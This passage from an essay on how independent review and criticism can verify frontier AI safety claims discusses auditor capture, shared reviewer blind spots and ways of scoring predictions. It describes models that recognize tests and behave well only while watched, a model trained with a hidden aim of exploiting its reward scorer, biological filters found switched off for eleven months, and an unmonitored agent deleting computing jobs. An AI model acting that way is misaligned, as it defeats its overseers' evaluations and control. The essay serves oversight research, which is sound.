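The developer had to give up its original claim, but it now has a better one. It could still ignore the hospital objection, and the register would cause it only embarrassment. A regulator would need the power to restrict sales to hospitals, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would not cover a danger short of an imminent catastrophe.

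### What could go wrong

Companies may capture the people who are supposed to check them. Even if a developer can't choose its evaluator, it can lobby the designating body, lend it experts and offer its staff better-paid jobs. Under the FRONTIER Act, congressional auditors would report every year on how independent verification organizations were from the AI industry, which would help people notice capture but wouldn't stop it. A body with several kinds of members, including some whom neither the industry nor the safety organizations had chosen, would be harder to capture but also slower.

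Cost is a weaker objection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an early version of the auditor register. That is expensive for a list of auditors, but very little compared with what frontier developers spend. Staffing an opposing team would also cost little. The review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, so thirty such reviews a year would occupy about ten people full-time. If teams with proper access needed five times as long, the same number of reviews would occupy about fifty people.

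Finding those fifty people may be harder than paying them. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. They would certify individuals with practical tests, and would slip some of these into normal work so that evaluators couldn't tell them from real cases. Several small organizations could also share a job that none could do alone. These measures will take years to produce many new evaluators. Until then, a government that demanded a full audit of every model would probably get hurried audits, so it should start with the most dangerous models and uses.

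Delay is a serious problem because, by Kalkar and colleagues' figures, leading developers release a new model about every two months. The hypothetical dispute over a single network could easily outlast the model. Brundage and colleagues would examine slow-changing areas such as a company's management periodically, review major changes when they happen, and check fast-changing software automatically, which would leave less to do for each release. A dispute also needs a deadline and a rule about whether the model stays on sale in the meantime. If it does, the developer gains by prolonging the dispute, though giving the panel only a few weeks to decide would limit this. If the model comes off sale, a rival gains by starting a dispute. Requiring checkable evidence before anyone can hold up a release would make that harder.

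The hardest objection to answer is that an official seal may make people feel safer than they are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about managing the risks of frontier AI. An evaluator can follow every rule and still use a method that cannot detect the danger. California will have to state prominently that publishing its criteria does not endorse any AI system, but a customer who sees "verified" on a product's website is unlikely to look for that statement.

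A single pass mark would invite this mistake, so the public record should give the level of assurance, the uses that nobody tested and the objections that remain open, and be short enough for a customer to read. Evaluators should also be able to report "we could not tell" without it being treated as a failure of their work. Developers will dislike having that result on a product page, but for some dangers it may be the most accurate one currently possible.

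## Can a claim that has survived criticism still be false?

A safety claim could pass every stage described in the last section and still be false, because what a model can do doesn't depend on how well people argued about it.

*Inclusion and Objectivity* (Levisohn 2001) makes this point with a dispute about AIDS. Around 2000, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, publicly doubted that HIV causes the disease, as did a few dissident scientists. Most researchers shut the dissidents out, which on Levisohn's reading of Longino made the mainstream theory less objective. But Levisohn argues that a theory is correct because of how the world is, not because its supporters are inclusive. Longino can answer part of this, since tempered equality lets a community stop listening to people who ignore its replies. She accepts that a fair discussion can end in a false conclusion, but her critics think this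 matters more than she allows.

### Goldman, Kitcher and Solomon

Alvin Goldman thinks people should judge a practice by whether it leads them to the truth, which he measures in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) by how strongly they believe the true answer to a question. Suppose a review raises customers' confidence that a model is safe from 50 to 90 percent. This moves them 40 points closer to the truth if the model is safe and 40 points further from it if it isn't. If four in five claims that pass such reviews are true, customers end up 24 points closer to the truth on average, but if only two in five are true, they end up 8 points further away. The reviews could be equally open and fair in both cases, so Goldman would want to know how often the claims are true before recommending the reviews.

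Philip Kitcher also ties knowledge to truth, and he thinks people can recognize truth by using their beliefs to predict and change the world. In a 1990 paper on how scientists divide their work, he argued that even the desire for credit can help them find the truth. Scientists who want credit will leave a crowded line of research for a neglected one, so together they may explore more possibilities than scientists who all back the most likely theory.

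Miriam Solomon goes further and argues that science has often succeeded without norms like Longino's. One of her examples in *Social Empiricism* (2001) is continental drift. Geologists took sides partly according to where they worked and whom they respected. They still came to agree in the 1960s that continents move, and Solomon thinks they were right to, because by then only that theory had empirical successes of its own. She and Alan Richardson complained in 2005 that Longino had not shown that communities do better science when they meet her conditions.

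Longino's main reply is that she never said good criticism was enough for knowledge. In *The Fate of Knowledge*, a claim counts as knowledge only if a suitable community has accepted it after criticism and it fits its subject well enough for people to carry out their projects. A false claim about a model could fail the second condition no matter how much criticism it had survived. She also objects that Goldman and Kitcher treat social influences and good reasoning as opposites, when people do much of their reasoning by arguing with each other. Nobody can compare a theory directly with the truth, so people who want to favour truth-seeking practices still need some way to identify them.

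A defender of Longino can add that the geologists had journals, shared standards and rivals eager to prove them wrong. They partly met her conditions, so their success doesn't show that science can do without those conditions. But Solomon is right that somebody would still have to check whether the conditions helped. The geologists also had half a century to settle the matter, while a hospital has to decide whether to use a model before its successor comes out.

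### Five reviewers and one shared assumption

Surviving criticism is evidence for a claim if critics would probably have found any flaw that existed. Suppose a safety case has a serious flaw, and each of five reviewers has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent.

Now suppose all five assume that the model did its best on the tests, and there is a 10 percent chance that this assumption is false and hides the flaw from all of them. The chance that they all miss the flaw is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.0003), or about 10 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how little extra reviewers add if they share an assumption. The outsider in the last row of the table doesn't share the assumption, but she is a poorer reviewer and misses half of all flaws.

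| Reviewers | All miss the flaw, if mistakes are independent | All miss the flaw, if the reviewers share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 28% |
| Five | 0.03% | 10% |
| Ten | 0.00001% | 10% |
| Five and the outsider | 0.02% | 5% |

Doubling the number of similar reviewers leaves the risk at 10 percent, while adding one mediocre outsider halves it.

Criticism can bring readers closer to the truth even when reviewers share an assumption, which is a partial reply to Longino's critics. With the same numbers, suppose also that 30 percent of safety cases have a serious flaw and that reviewers never object to a sound one. If five reviewers who share the assumption find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 30 percent to about 4 percent, or one in 24. But a reader who thought the five were independent would put the chance at about one in 7,000, and might rely on the model for something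 far too dangerous.

### Why AI reviewers may all miss the same flaw

A model that recognizes tests can mislead every evaluator at once, even if each evaluator writes a different test. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still underrates the problem, because test recognition does the most damage when a model is dangerous. A harmless model that notices a test will behave as it would have anyway, but a dangerous one may behave well until the test is over.

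Tests that have reached their ceiling cause a different shared error. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes about half the time. It put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on software tasks. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly reached the test's ceiling, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Everyone who relies on the test shares this uncertainty. Harder tests are becoming more expensive to write and grade, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

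The human timings behind the test may also be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the estimated pace of progress hardly changes under different assumptions about these timings. But if the timings were all off by as much as people differ, a model's time horizon could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data. If METR did assign tasks that way, anyone who cites its figures has repeated the resulting error.

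In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Its staff considered none of the models' designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models had been clearly below it. A computer can't score work like this, so the result depends on what a few people at METR consider a good evaluation. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

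A developer that can no longer rule out a danger can act as if the danger were real. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* mentions that OpenAI added protections to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent because it couldn't rule out that those systems would help someone make a biological weapon. This precaution is sensible, though customers then depend on the protections.

Evaluators who learned the same methods can share blind spots, as Harding's argument suggests, and some AI reviewers now have even more in common with the models they review. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check a draft of the August report's section on misalignment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms that Anthropic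 called fair. One was that some test material had leaked into the training data, which could make scores on those tests misleading. An AI reviewer can therefore be useful, but Mythos 5 was itself under review and may share any blind spot that Anthropic's training gave the other models.

Reviews also take longer than models stay current. METR's November review of automated research covered models as of 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR has limited capacity and may measure new models late or skip them. Anyone who applies an old review to a new model has to assume that the new model is like the one reviewed, but Anthropic warns that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

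### The filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people generated the 133 million exchanges mentioned in the first section. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of those vendors had weak screening.

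A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the log of what they would have caught, so nobody could discover the problem by reading the log. A single mistake had disabled what appeared to be two safeguards, much as one false assumption could mislead all five reviewers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, gives the same main figures as The Next Web.

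Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors and staff had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is fairly reassuring, but the conclusion depends on one Claude model having flagged the right conversations.

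Anthropic had published its February report while the filters were off, and hadn't considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. In August it changed its February verdict on the danger of known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Outsiders had reviewed Anthropic's safety work several times during those eleven months but had examined other things. METR had reviewed Bowman and colleagues' pilot report on sabotage and the February report's section on automated research. A METR staff member had also attacked the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents.

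The public contests to break Anthropic's filters would not have helped either, since contestants were trying to get past filters that were running.

The February verdict is therefore a poor example of a false claim surviving criticism, because METR's criticism did not cover that part of the report. It does show how reviewers can miss an unstated assumption, since they could spend months looking for ways around a filter without asking whether it was on. Anthropic learned of a separate problem on the same kind of platform from an outside tip. Contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to several models, including, for about two weeks, Claude Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

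### How to find out whether credible claims are true

An organizer can measure how often reviewers miss flaws by planting some. Suppose the organizer hides 20 flaws in a safety case and its logs, and the reviewers find 15, or three quarters. If they also find six genuine flaws, there were probably about eight, so about two remain. This estimate works only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the genuine ones. The organizer should therefore be someone who doesn't share the reviewers' assumptions.

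In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. They then challenged four teams to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. This supports the case for deeper access, though a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

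Developers can test safeguards more simply. If Anthropic's staff had tested every platform weekly with a harmless request that the filters should block, they would probably have found the gap within days.

Developers can also make dated predictions, as Cotra did on 14 January 2026. She predicted that the best model's time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. By 5 March METR had estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6, and she wrote that her forecasts felt much too conservative. Readers could see how her view had changed because she had published numbers. But the wide interval around METR's estimate shows that people can't score a prediction more precisely than they can measure the outcome.

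Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer predicts a 5 percent chance that anyone will get its model into one of the forty practice networks within six months. If somebody does, the developer scores (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, and if nobody does, it scores 0.0025. One score proves little, but after a hundred such predictions readers could check whether about five of the events had happened, which they couldn't do if the developer had only called each chance "very low".

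Nobody can usefully score a prediction about catastrophe itself. If the yearly risk is one in ten million, a year will almost certainly pass without a catastrophe, but 999 years in 1,000 would also pass without one if the risk were one in a thousand. Developers should instead predict smaller events on which their safety case depends, such as whether an evaluator will find a way around a filter.

Someone also has to score past safety claims, as Anthropic did when it changed its February verdict. An outside body should do this for every claim on a fixed date, since a developer that chooses which claims to revisit can leave out its worst mistakes. The scorer should record whether both the verdict and the reasons for it held up, because a developer that was right by luck may be wrong next time.

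Incident records can reveal an assumption that several companies share. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three incidents described in the first section. Anthropic then encouraged other developers to search theirs. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have gone on believing that its tests were sealed off from the internet.

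A record of incidents can include only what somebody noticed. ai.rud.is describes an agent at Anthropic that deleted a large number of computing jobs while nobody was monitoring it, and staff found out only because of the damage. Anthropic's monitor checked 0.2 percent of the category of traffic in which all the cybersecurity incidents happened. If it picked conversations at random, about 350 would have to go wrong before it had an even chance of catching one. A short list of incidents may therefore mean only that a company checked little of its traffic, so developers should also publish how much they check.

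With enough scored claims, researchers could start to answer Solomon by checking whether claims that had gone through open criticism turned out to be true more often than claims that only a developer's own staff had read. They would have to adjust for critics' focus on the most capable models, whose risks are the hardest to judge.
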